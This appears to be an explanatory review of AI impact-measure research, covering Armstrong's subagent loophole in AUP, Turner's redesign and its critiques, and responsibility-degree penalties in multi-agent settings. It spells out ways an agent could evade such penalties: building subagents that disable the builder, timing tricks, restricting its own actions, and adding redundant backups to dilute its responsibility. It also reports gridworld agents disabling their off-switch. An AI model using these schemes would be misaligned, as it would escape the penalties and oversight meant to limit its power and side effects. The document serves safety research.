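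This result also holds beyond the example. A builder and a fully cooperative subagent could together do at least as much as the builder can do with the subagent as programmed. So if the builder's ability has not fallen below the baseline, neither has the pair's. The inequality does not limit the pair's gains, however, because the pair may be far more powerful than the builder.

### Penalties on both

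AUP penalises both gains and losses, so the agent building the subagent has to satisfy two conditions. Actual events must not push any auxiliary reward above its baseline value, and the agent must remain able to raise each reward to that value. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in his pocket while carrying a bank card, so that he could always get more.

When the builder has one set of legs and the red button is 8 moves away, it needs a subagent that obeys slowly. The subagent must stay within 8 moves of the button and, if the builder orders it there, take exactly 8 turns to arrive. A later arrival would reduce the builder's ability, and an earlier one would increase it.

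A powerful subagent could do this for many auxiliary rewards at once. Armstrong imagines one that has disabled its builder, so that the builder can only do nothing or ask for more of some auxiliary reward. If the builder does nothing, the subagent keeps every reward at or below its baseline value. If the builder asks for more of one, the subagent brings that reward to exactly its baseline value. The builder never asks, but because it could, its attainable utilities all equal their baseline values and the penalty is zero, however powerful the subagent has become. Meeting these conditions for many rewards would be hard, but the subagent can use all its new power to meet them.

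Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the penalty on gains, which a subagent can get around, also keeps the agent from disabling its off-switch. They tested relative reachability and AUP with the inaction baseline in a gridworld where the agent could disable the switch. It did so under the versions that penalised only losses, but left the switch alone under the versions that penalised gains as well. A designer who dropped the penalty on gains, to keep only the part that a subagent cannot defeat, might therefore lose this protection.

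### The results together

Armstrong's short post *Subagents and impact measures* summarizes his conclusions in several tables. The table below combines them. The stepwise baseline column assumes no inaction rollouts.

| Measure | What it penalises | Can the builder make a subagent without a penalty? | Does a subagent defeat it under the stepwise baseline? | Does a subagent defeat it under the inaction baseline? |
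|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the state of the world | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Losses in the agent's ability | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP | Gains and losses in the agent's ability | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

Relative reachability allows construction because assembling a robot need not make any state unreachable. (This assumes that the states do not include details of the agent and its subagents, such as whether a particular robot exists.) AUP only "probably" allows it, because a half-built robot tends to increase the builder's abilities. The "mostly" for AUP means that a subagent gets around the limit on gains but not the limit on losses. "Mostly" is also the fairer verdict on the version that Turner and colleagues tested, because inaction rollouts act like an inaction baseline once the subagent exists.

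A commenter on the tables pointed out that relative reachability and AUP formally have the same problem, since a subagent adds power that neither measure counts. The problem matters more for AUP because AUP is supposed to limit the agent's power, whereas relative reachability is supposed to preserve the agent's options. Armstrong also thought subagents undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability.

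### How much of the fault lies with the baseline

Armstrong's first comparison of the measures did not separate the baseline from the measure of ability. Krakovna objected and wondered whether the stepwise baseline was entirely to blame. She expected AUP, like relative reachability, to be safe under an inaction baseline, and suspected that twenty billion questions would fail under a stepwise one. She was right about twenty billion questions but only partly right about AUP, because in the two-button world a subagent gets around AUP's limit on gains even with an inaction baseline.

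The stepwise baseline has faults even without a subagent, as the example of the agent that leaves the door open showed. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more dangerous case, in which an agent is driving a car toward a red light and a pedestrian. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. After that, running the light incurs no further penalty, and stopping probably does. An agent that builds a subagent and then does nothing is in a similar position, because whatever the subagent does next has become the default.

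The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the driver too often on the winding road, but an earlier version of that example by Krakovna and colleagues shows the opposite error. In that version, the agent could spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because the car would have crashed if the agent had done nothing.

The two-button world also narrows the disagreement between Krakovna and Armstrong over whether creating a subagent incurs a penalty. The subagent defeats the rule against gaining the power to do X, but the rule against doing X survives if, as Krakovna argued, the penalty reflects what the subagent goes on to do. Armstrong agrees that it does under an inaction baseline.

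Whether that matters depends on what the penalty is for. A designer who mainly wants to prevent side effects such as broken vases may be content with a penalty on what the subagent actually does. But in the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner wrote that he usually thinks of impact measures as a way to stop catastrophic power-seeking, and that unless a superhuman agent is stopped from seeking power in this way, preventing side effects is a lost cause. Even with the inaction baseline, AUP fails at that purpose.

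### The 2023 review

In their review, Naiff and Goel accept Armstrong's result that a subagent can get around an indexical penalty on gaining an ability, but not one on losing it. They are less reassured than Armstrong about relative reachability. A subagent does not defeat that measure directly, but nothing in the measure stops the agent and subagent from gaining power, and a sufficiently powerful agent can do a great deal of damage while keeping its options open. For example, an agent that could rebuild any vase perfectly could smash them all and still be able to reach every state with intact vases. They think extra power does less to weaken the "twenty billion questions" measure, because it registers the broken vases themselves.

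Nayebi has since proved a safety guarantee that extends to agents which create other agents. It bounds the probability of a safety violation if the agent has learned each part of its utility accurately and plans almost optimally. That utility has five parts in strict order of priority, and only one is a version of AUP, so the guarantee does not show that an AUP penalty alone would be enough.

Naiff and Goel also regard subagents as a symptom of a wider problem, since an agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building a subagent. Armstrong describes an escape that needs no second actor. An indexical penalty depends on what the agent could do, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. If the builder in the two-button world could lock its legs to walk only straight ahead, it could no longer turn aside to the red button. It could then take the short corridor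 itself without gaining attainable utility, so it would incur no penalty.

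## Attempts to mend the penalty

A subagent escapes AUP because the penalty covers only what the builder could do, and compares it only with what the builder could do after a no-op. Armstrong and his commenters considered changing each of these restrictions. In 2020 Turner went further and redefined the penalty in terms of the agent's own reward.

### Counting the subagent's ability

In the two-button world, the builder incurs no penalty even when the subagent is one move from the red button. The obvious repair is to add the subagent's attainable utility to the penalty calculation. The subagent could collect 0.95 from its position, so the builder would incur a penalty of 0.287, the same as if the builder had walked there itself.

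Armstrong would have liked to calculate the subagent's attainable utility, but he could not see how to define what the subagent "could" do. The designer has to specify which policies are open to the subagent, and the builder need not make anything that chooses between policies. It can make a robot that only ever goes straight ahead, or set a boulder rolling down the corridor. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south as it passed the red button, because its momentum and the laws of physics determine its path. A hard-wired robot's program and the laws of physics likewise determine its path, and Armstrong asked how the robot was supposed to differ from the boulder.

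The possibility of programming the robot differently does not distinguish it from the boulder, which the builder could have pushed in another direction. Both options belong to the builder, and its attainable utility already includes them until it releases the robot or the boulder. After that, the builder no longer has those options in either case.

The designer must also say in advance which things count as subagents. A rule that subagents inherit the builder's penalty has the same problem. In a 2021 podcast interview, Daniel Filan raised a similar distinction with Turner. In the example where the wind knocks over a vase after the agent opens a door, the penalty might treat the wind differently from people's reactions, if it could tell which parts of the environment are agents. Turner's intuition was that this would get messy and leave edge cases to exploit. A builder is well placed to exploit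 them because it designs the thing the penalty has to classify.

The boulder argument is less worrying for long, complicated tasks. A subagent that has to cope with surprises can't be much like a boulder, so a designer has a better chance of recognising it. But the builder in the two-button world only needs something that follows a fixed route.

### Dropping the comparison with doing nothing

A commenter on Armstrong's illustrated post considered deleting the term Q_R(s, no-op) from the AUP formula. The penalty for each auxiliary reward would then be Q_R(s, a), so the agent would be penalized at every step for whatever ability it had, even while idle.

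The commenter immediately saw that if a person nearby becomes good at achieving R, the agent may be able to get R just by waiting, which raises its attainable utility and its penalty. The agent therefore has a reason to keep people weak. The commenter said that both this problem and the original loophole arise because the penalty does not distinguish people from subagents.

Turner replied that the agent would want to stop people from optimising R, but not from gaining the ability to do so, and only if it could observe the full state of the world. Someone who could press the red button but has no wish to adds nothing to the agent's attainable utility. Turner thought the deletion was a fairly good idea if the agent sees only part of the world, presumably because the auxiliary rewards would depend only on what the agent observes.

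That narrows the harm, but few designers would want an agent that still has a motive to stop people from pursuing an assortment of goals. The deletion doesn't deal with the subagent either. In the teleporter corridor, the idle builder would incur a penalty of 65.6 at every step, and this would not change when the subagent learned to teleport. But if the subagent walled up all the alcoves, the builder's attainable utility would drop to zero and the penalty would drop with it, which would give the builder a new reason to get itself disabled.

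The same commenter doubted that any compact formula would be enough. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on many things, such as Carl's age, and a robust measure might have to encode such facts. Turner answered that responsibility is a red herring in measuring impact, and that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments. The complex environment he had tested, SafeLife, has no subagents.

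### Turner's redesign

Turner had found another loophole, in a version of AUP whose only auxiliary reward is for survival. This reward is 1 at each step if the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Gathering resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world all increase the agent's attainable utility for survival, so a penalty on it is a reasonable proxy for a penalty on power. But the agent could build a machine that monitors it for signs that it is pursuing survival and, if it finds them, limits the agent to the prospects of survival it started with. The agent can then gain any amount of power for its task without changing its attainable utility for survival.

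Turner argued that agents seek power to achieve their own goals. Any other goal is only a proxy for power, and an agent that searches hard enough will find plans that advance its own goal without affecting the proxy. He therefore made the agent's own reward, R, the auxiliary reward, so that any increase in its ability to achieve R would count toward the penalty.

The redesign rests on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which says that when an agent with a badly chosen goal causes a catastrophe, it tends to do so because power is useful for that goal. If so, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, even if its goal is badly chosen.

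The agent actually maximises the penalised reward, R_AUP, and not R. Could it become much better at getting R_AUP while its ability to get R stays level? Let V_R(s) be its attainable utility for R from state s, and V_AUP(s) its attainable utility for R_AUP. R_AUP is R minus a penalty that is never negative, so every policy earns at least as much R as R_AUP. Therefore, in every state,

V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s).

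A penalty that keeps V_R low also puts an upper limit on V_AUP. Turner noted that V_AUP can still rise to that limit, though this didn't seem like a big problem to him.

He then made three more changes. A Q-value includes the reward for the current step, so the penalty as it stood would charge the agent for doing its task. Turner compared only the attainable utilities of the states that follow. (The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab whatever reward it can get in a single step.)

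Turner next changed how the penalty was scaled. He and his colleagues had divided it by the no-op Q-values, which makes it smaller as the agent becomes more powerful. Turner thought the penalty should instead grow with the agent's power, because an agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 of the maximum reward by being more useful, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. He therefore divided by the amount the agent loses by doing nothing for a step. If this is zero, because doing nothing is optimal, the agent does nothing.

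Finally, he removed the penalty on losses. With no auxiliary goals left to protect, he saw no reason to charge an agent for using up a one-off reward or for choosing a mild plan. The result is his equation 5:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · max(E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, no-op)).

Here s′ is the state after action a, s″ is the state after a no-op, and E is the expected value.

### The door, the vase and the off-switch

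The example of the robot with the vase and the door shows that Equation 5 behaves quite differently from the original AUP. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's attainable utility is 0.729 when it is three steps from the door. Stepping forward, which breaks the vase, raises this to 0.810, while doing nothing leaves it at 0.729, a difference of 0.081. Equation 5 divides this difference by 0.729 − 0.656 = 0.073, so the penalty is 1.11λ.

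The next two steps towards the door also incur a penalty of 1.11λ each. With discounting, the three penalties add up to 3.01λ, and the reward for reaching the door is worth 0.729. The robot therefore walks through the vase if λ is below 0.242, and otherwise stays put.

Under the redesigned penalty, the robot never goes round the vase. Stepping aside incurs no penalty, but each of the four steps after it does, for a total of 3.44λ, and the reward is worth only 0.590. The longer route therefore has a higher penalty and a lower reward than the shorter one. The robot went round under the original AUP only because of the auxiliary goal of filling the vase, and the redesign drops that goal.

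Turner reported one test of equation 5, in the gridworld with the off-switch. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch, so it has to disable the switch to finish the level. An agent using a version of the earlier penalty that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch whenever λ was at most 1. Finishing the level earned it a reward of 1 and a penalty of about λ, because the end of the level eliminated all its auxiliary goals. The redesigned agent disabled the switch only when λ was at most 0.125. Finishing the level carried no penalty in itself, but each step of the best route there did.

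This is an improvement, since the agent accepts shutdown over a much wider range of λ. But in this gridworld, an agent that accepts shutdown looks the same as an agent that avoids every useful action because the penalty is too high. Turner left open whether equation 5 would encourage mild but useful plans in richer environments.

### A subagent that is finished on time

Turner believed the redesign would rule out Armstrong's trick. A subagent could keep the penalty at zero by making all the builder's actions equally good for R, but Turner thought this would leave the builder unable to do better at R, so it would have no reason to make such a subagent. A commenter replied that the Q-values refer only to the builder's actions. The subagent can therefore cripple the builder, so that none of the builder's actions makes any difference, and then pursue R freely while the builder still collects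 the reward.

The penalty for building the subagent remains. If the subagent is the best way to get R, each turn of work on it increases the builder's attainable utility for R, and equation 5 penalises that increase. A commenter called Ofer found a way to avoid this penalty, which Armstrong described in a private message that Turner published.

The builder begins by writing the subagent's program, which depends on when the subagent is finished. If the builder finishes it on schedule, the subagent restrains the builder for one turn, during which neither does anything useful, and then pursues R. If the builder finishes it a turn late, the subagent pursues R at once. In the teleporter corridor, where building takes 10 turns and the subagent needs 3 more to reach the blue button, the two schedules compare as follows:

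| | Turns to finish the subagent | Turns restrained | Turns to the blue button | Total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build without a pause | 10 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229 |
| Pause once while building | 11 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229 |

At every turn, the builder's attainable utility for R is the same whether it works on the subagent or pauses. The numerator in equation 5 is therefore zero, and building incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the builder can stay idle without a penalty, as before.

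A subagent with no timing rule would be worth 0.9¹³ = 0.254, so the delay reduces the builder's return by only 0.025. Without the rule, the builder would incur a penalty of 1.11λ on each of the ten building turns, for a discounted total of 7.24λ. The rule is therefore worthwhile for any λ above about 0.0035, far below the 0.125 at which the redesigned agent began to accept shutdown.

The trick fails if working and pausing are equally good and nothing else is better, a complication that Armstrong's message does not spell out. Doing nothing is then optimal, so the denominator is zero as well, and under Turner's rule the builder must do nothing. After that pause, the subagent is late and the ordinary penalty returns. The trick therefore needs some other action that is slightly better than building. Armstrong did assume that building was only close to optimal, and a builder could presumably arrange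 this by keeping a slightly quicker method available and never using it. The trick works without such an action against versions of the redesign from before Turner changed the denominator.

Turner accepted the counterexample. He observed that once he had removed the choice of auxiliary reward, the next weak point was the exact definition of inaction. He had already written that a randomly chosen action would work as well as the no-op as a baseline. A commenter suggested that this might stop the subagent, because an idle builder would no longer automatically match the baseline, but soon withdrew the idea. A builder with many possible actions can arrange for nearly all of them to leave the subagent pursuing R, which makes a random action no different from doing nothing.

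Turner pointed out that people had often claimed some problem doomed AUP, and that a design change had solved it each time. Armstrong replied that he had broken the impact measures that people had just as often said would work. Turner granted that this problem had survived all his other improvements, but he considered this only weak evidence that it couldn't be solved. He also basically agreed with Armstrong's broader diagnosis that an agent can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions.

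### What the redesigned penalty measures

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that equation 5 does not measure power. He showed that every step of an optimal plan after the first incurs the same penalty, λ/γ, which is the 1.11λ that the robot incurred on its way to the door. He concluded that the penalties add up to infinity, so the agent could never settle on the optimal policy, but he did not discount them. With discounting, the total is at most λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or 11.1λ when γ is 0.9, and the agent can follow the optimal policy if λ is small enough.

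His main point still holds after the correction. When the reward depends only on the state, the penalty is λ/γ multiplied by the share of the best available gain that the action achieves. A step towards a door and a step towards world domination incur the same penalty if each is the best action available. Shah found something similar when he replaced the denominator with a constant. In a deterministic world where a no-op changes nothing, the agent is in effect penalized for being in good states, in proportion to how good they are for R. He compared both versions to satisficing, where an agent settles for a result that is good enough, and to quantilization, where it picks at random from the better actions. He would rather use one of those because they are simpler.

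Another commenter described how an agent might exploit the scaling. If the best action at some moment offers a huge gain, then an action with a tenth of that gain incurs only a tenth of the penalty, though it may still bring a lot of power. An agent could try to create such moments, for example by giving up the chance to colonise distant galaxies in a way that made the penalty for taking total control of the Milky Way small.

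Turner's answer relied on how a designer would choose λ, starting with a very large value and lowering it slowly until the agent did something useful. This is safe if the penalty for any catastrophic plan is, say, ten times the penalty for the most impactful plan the designer would accept. Turner thought such a margin was achievable, since rewards can be bounded and a reasonable plan should earn a fair part of the maximum. He had not shown that equation 5 provides that margin, and said that nobody should use the equation in a highly capable system yet.

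Shah also doubted the idea behind the equation, that an agent can optimise for something without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner gave the example of a factory owner who tells the manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but not to increase production capacity or upgrade the machines. Shah thought this made sense only because the owner had named the forbidden actions, and even then he was unsure what they covered. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel supplier with fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them.

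### Krakovna's objections

Krakovna saw no reason to expect that limiting an agent's ability to pursue its own reward would protect what people care about. Random auxiliary rewards cover many possible outcomes, some of which matter to people, whereas the agent's own reward is assumed to be the wrong one. She expected the redesigned agent either to do nothing or to optimise its reward outright, depending on λ, and said that it could not avoid side effects even in principle. The robot with the vase behaves as she predicted.

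Turner agreed that the redesign would do badly in SafeLife, but said he had built it for a different problem. A superintelligent agent might work out that breaking vases would get it into trouble, and avoid breaking them for as long as people had power over it. In his view, the main danger would be the agent taking that power away, and it could get around random auxiliary rewards with something like Armstrong's subagent. Krakovna was not convinced that the danger comes mainly from power-seeking. She imagined an AI that is rewarded for designing new viruses. If a virus escaped and caused a pandemic, that might not make the AI any better at designing viruses. The redesign would then penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for the pandemic.

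This objection applies to any penalty that covers only the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, not just to equation 5, so a different denominator or baseline would not answer it.

She also thought that one gridworld was far too little testing, and proposed an environment with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, it does so while also taking over the world, or it does nothing. A good penalty would produce the first outcome at some value of λ, while a bad one would go straight from takeover to inaction as λ increased. Turner conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as hoped. For superintelligent systems, he remained slightly more optimistic about penalties based on the agent's own reward.

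### Turner's later view

Even in 2020, Turner was more interested in what impact measures had taught him about power than in using them to restrain advanced AI. By the time of his interview with Filan, he leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to stop a utility-maximising agent from seeking power, though he still saw some chance of a workable measure of an agent's ability to pursue its main goal. He expected that if developers could choose how much impact to allow, competition would push somebody to allow too much. He also said that a sufficiently capable AUP agent should not be called corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction.

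Turner has since rejected an assumption behind this work, that reward functions specify an agent's goals. His 2020 posts now open with a warning that this is a misconception. He later argued that rewards during training shape the network's decision-making habits, and that the trained agent need not value reward at all. In October 2024, he wrote that work on low-impact AI had not yet mattered for advanced systems. He thought AUP might one day help train language-model agents to check with their users before taking high-impact actions, but that simply asking them to do so might be enough.

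If Turner is right about reward, a trained agent will not necessarily behave like Armstrong's builder, which finds and carries out the best plan for its penalised reward. But the same reasoning weakens the case for the redesign, because the inequality V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s) limits only the reward an agent could get, not what a network trained on that reward will try to do.

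## How redundancy lowers a degree of responsibility

Researchers already work on agents that consider their share of responsibility for an outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives each agent a utility that trades off reward against responsibility, and computes the strategies a group of such agents would settle on. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) shows how an agent can choose strategies that reliably minimise its expected degree of responsibility.

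An agent can reduce its share of responsibility by making the bad outcome less likely, as the designer hopes. It can also do so by adding other causes of that outcome, as Ana could by getting somebody to slide the other bolt.

### Causal models

Computer scientists often define degrees of responsibility using a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that determine the values of some from the values of others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses a forest fire as an example. L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start a fire, the equation is F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is F = min(L, M). Conditions outside the model determine whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist drops the match.

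Suppose that lightning struck, the arsonist dropped a match, and either was enough to burn the forest. To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace the equation for M with M = 0 and leave the other equations alone. Then F = max(1, 0) = 1, so the forest still burns. It also burns without the lightning. On the but-for test, neither the match nor the lightning caused the fire, just as neither Ana nor Ben locked Carla out.

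Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl avoided this problem by testing an act under a contingency, which means first setting some of the other variables to chosen values. The match is a cause because the fire would depend on it if lightning didn't strike. To prevent a contingency from making an act count as a cause when it wasn't one, they also required that the outcome still happen under the contingency when the act takes place, even if variables on the path from the act to the outcome are reset to their actual values.

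### From causes to degrees

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern turn this test into a number. An act that is not a cause of the outcome has degree of responsibility 0. An act that is a cause has degree 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of variables that must change before the outcome depends on the act. If either the match or the lightning alone would start the fire, removing the lightning makes the fire depend on the match, so N is 1 and the match has degree 1/2. The lightning has degree 1/2 for the same reason. If the fire needs both, it already depends on each, so each has degree 1.

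Their best-known example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would have to switch first, making the vote 6–5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5 to begin with, each of the six winning voters has degree 1. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter has degree 1/501. The degrees don't have to add up to 1. They total 6 for the 6–5 vote and 11/6 for the 11–0 vote.

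An action's degree of responsibility can depend on how detailed the model is. Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, both with perfect aim, and Suzy's stone gets there first. In a simple model where the bottle breaks if either of them throws, each throw has degree 1/2. A more detailed model adds variables for whose stone hits the bottle. In that model, Billy's stone hits only if Suzy's doesn't, so his throw is not a cause and has degree 0.

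Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies the modeller allows. Billy's stone did not in fact hit the bottle. If the modeller holds that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived had Suzy not thrown. Nothing has changed from its actual value, so N is 0 and her degree is 1. But in this contingency Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses, which contradicts his perfect aim. If the modeller rules it out, the next best contingency is that Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree is 1/2.

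### Degree of blame

Calculating a degree of responsibility assumes that the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. None of them knows who has the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

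Blame can therefore be low when responsibility is high. An agent that wrongly believed nine others were about to cause the same harm would have a degree of blame of 1/10, even if it acted alone and had a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may instead use the beliefs an agent should have had. For example, a doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing its side effects has no blame given what she believed, but a good deal given what she would have believed after checking.

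### Redundancy gaming

Chockler and Halpern do not consider an agent that takes its degree of responsibility into account when planning. The calculations below are therefore not theirs, but they use the definition unchanged.

Suppose an agent's act is enough to cause some harm, and k independent backups also act, each enough to cause the harm alone. All k backups must change before the harm depends on the agent, so the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1). Suppose also that the harm brings the agent a benefit of 1, and that the penalty is 10 times its degree of responsibility.

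| Backups | Share | Penalty | Benefit minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5 | −4 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2 | −1 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With at least ten backups, the agent gains more from the act than it loses to the penalty. A heavier penalty only raises the number of backups it needs. If the penalty is 1,000 times the agent's share of responsibility, it needs a thousand.

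Making backups usually takes resources. If each backup lowers the agent's score by 0.02, the agent does best with 21 of them and comes out 0.13 ahead. If each lowers it by more than about 0.026, no number of backups makes the deed worthwhile. This limit would protect against an agent that has to build robots as backups, but probably not against one that can start copies of a program.

Penalizing the agent for blame instead of responsibility does not help much. If each backup has an even chance of acting, the agent's expected share of responsibility with k backups is (1 − 0.5^(k+1)) / (0.5(k+1)). The agent then needs about twenty backups instead of ten to dilute its share equally.

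Halpern mentions a variant in which the degree is 1/2^k instead of 1/(k+1), because in some contexts responsibility seems to fall faster as the number of changes grows. This would make a worse penalty, since four backups would already reduce it to 10/16 = 0.625. Another of his variants gives variables weights, so that changing an important one counts for more. The agent could then reach the same share with fewer backups by choosing ones with large weights.

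This property is useful for checking fault tolerance, and Chockler and Halpern recommend the measure for that purpose. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a system that answers a request with three grants when one would do. Each grant has degree 1/3, so the system still meets its specification if any two fail. An agent that wants to be sure of causing a harm would also add spares. Penalizing its degree of responsibility gives it another reason to add them, because they lower the penalty while making the harm more certain.

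American tort law avoids this dilution in some cases. Chockler and Halpern suppose that Suzy's and Billy's stones hit a $100 bottle at the same moment. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which suggests that each should pay $50. But under a standard legal principle, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink just because somebody else also caused the injury. If Billy cannot pay, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

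### Counting the act of building

The backups so far came from nowhere. If the agent built them, the model should include a variable for the building. Let B be 1 if the builder makes k subagents, each of which acts if it exists, and let D be 1 if the builder also does the deed directly. The harm happens if D is 1 or any subagent acts. (Chockler and Halpern don't discuss this model either.)

If only the subagents act, setting B to 0 stops all of them. No other change is needed, so building them has a degree of responsibility of 1. Each subagent's own act has degree 1/k.

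If the builder also acts directly, the harm depends on D once B is set to 0, and on B once D is set to 0. Only one change is needed in each case, so each act has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, regardless of the number of subagents. Redundancy can therefore at most halve the builder's penalty for either act, and a designer can cancel this reduction by doubling the penalty's weight or by adding the two penalties together.

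This protection depends on treating the building as a single act. If the builder makes the subagents one at a time, the model could have a separate variable for each act of building. All k of those acts must then change before the harm depends on the direct act, so the direct act's degree is again 1/(k+1). Adding up the degrees of all the builder's acts would bring the total back to 1, but a sum penalizes an agent too heavily when its plan has several necessary steps. Each necessary step has degree 1, so a harm that took five steps would receive five times the penalty of a harm that took one.

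### Shares for agents instead of acts

A better repair is to count by agent. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) applies degrees of responsibility to plans in which agents have different tasks, such as a road upgrade that misses its deadline. It uses a later definition by Halpern, in which several acts can form one cause together. If the plan needs n tasks and nobody does any of them, the n omissions together cause the failure, and each has degree 1/n. An agent that shirks alone has degree 1, so a penalty based on this degree would make a shirker better off when its colleagues shirk too.

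*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) defines the agent-level version of the degree as the highest value of m/k over all the causes of the outcome. Here k is the number of actions in a cause and its contingency together, and m is the number of actions in the cause that belong to the agent. If one agent slides ten bolts, any one of which would keep Carla out, the cause consists of all ten of the agent's acts, so its degree is 10/10 = 1.

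Triantafyllou and colleagues worried that an agent could still manipulate its own degree of responsibility. In their example, an assassin has two opportunities to reach a victim's table before dinner, and the assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first opportunity and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies.

If the assassin had not poisoned the water at the first opportunity, the policy would have led them to poison it at the second. Saving the victim therefore requires setting both actions to "don't poison". Triantafyllou and colleagues count only the first action as the cause, because that poisoning actually happened. The second belongs to the contingency, because the assassin would have faced a different situation by then. So m is 1, k is 2, and the assassin's share is 1/2. An assassin who did exactly the same things,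 but had planned to poison the water only at the first opportunity, would have a share of 1.

Their correction leaves the agent's own actions in the contingency out of the count. If w is the number of those actions, the ratio becomes

m / (k − w).

This is 1 for both assassins, because 1/(2 − 1) = 1. An agent can no longer lower its share by adopting a policy that would have done more harm later.

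### How causes and contingencies divide

The correction relies on a new rule, devised by Triantafyllou and colleagues, for sorting actions into causes and contingencies. They start from a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. For each action in the set, they compare what the agent knew when it acted with what it would have known at that moment if the actions in the set had been changed. The action is part of the cause if the two are the same and part of the contingency if they differ.

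The new rule also doesn't count an agent's choice as a cause when the agent had no control over the outcome. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine, and an assassin watches and then poisons the other one. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Halpern's later definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had chosen the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water. Under the new rule, only the poisoning is a cause.

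### The card game

To see how often the definitions disagree, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players holds cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, the top card of a shuffled deck is the prize, and each player bids a card. The team with the higher total bid wins points equal to the prize. The agents under study were two teammates who followed fixed rules, while their two opponents bid partly at random. The outcome to explain was the agents' failure to win, so for each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents lost or drew.

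In games of six rounds, the agents make 12 bids between them. In at least half of these games, Halpern's later definition wrongly treated at least two bids as causes when they belonged in the contingency, and the but-for definition did so for at least three. Correcting the detected errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of between 50% and 112%, depending on how the degrees were calculated. The ratio m/k was the most sensitive to this kind of error. It was much less sensitive to unnecessary actions in contingencies and causes, which affected it in only one of the 250 games.

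A five-round game illustrates the correction. Every player matches every prize, and the game ends in a 0–0 draw. The researchers list 19 combinations of changes that would have let the agents win. The first agent could have won by bidding a low card in the opening round, with no other change, so its share is 1. The second agent could also have won by bidding low there, but only together with one particular later bid. Based on their list, the second agent's share is 1/2 if that later bid counts, and 1 if the bid is its own and therefore isn't counted.

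No player in these games was trying to reduce their share of responsibility. The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters a great deal in ordinary play, and an agent under a penalty would have a motive to exploit the differences between definitions. The researchers searched exhaustively for causes, limited them to four actions, and assumed full knowledge of the players' policies and of the chance events.

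### A backup that never has to act

The assassin's second visit is a backup that happens only if the first attempt doesn't. An agent could instead give the backup role to somebody else, who would do the deed only if the agent didn't. Suppose the agent does the deed, so the backup never acts. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not work out this case, but their definitions determine the result.

The harm would have been prevented only if neither the agent nor the backup had acted. The agent's act is the cause, and the backup's inaction is the contingency, since the backup would have faced a different situation if the agent had not acted. So m is 1 and k is 2. The corrected share is 1 if the backup is the agent's own later action (w = 1), but stays at 1/2 if the backup is another agent (w = 0).

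With n standbys, each ready to step in if all the others fail, the agent's share of responsibility is 1/(n+1). Ten idle standbys therefore make the deed in the earlier table profitable, even though none of them does anything wrong.

The older definitions give different answers for the same case:

| Definition | The backup is the agent's own later action | The backup is another agent |
|---|---|---|
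| Chockler and Halpern, for the act | 1 | 1 |
| Alechina and colleagues, for the act | 1/2 | 1/2 |
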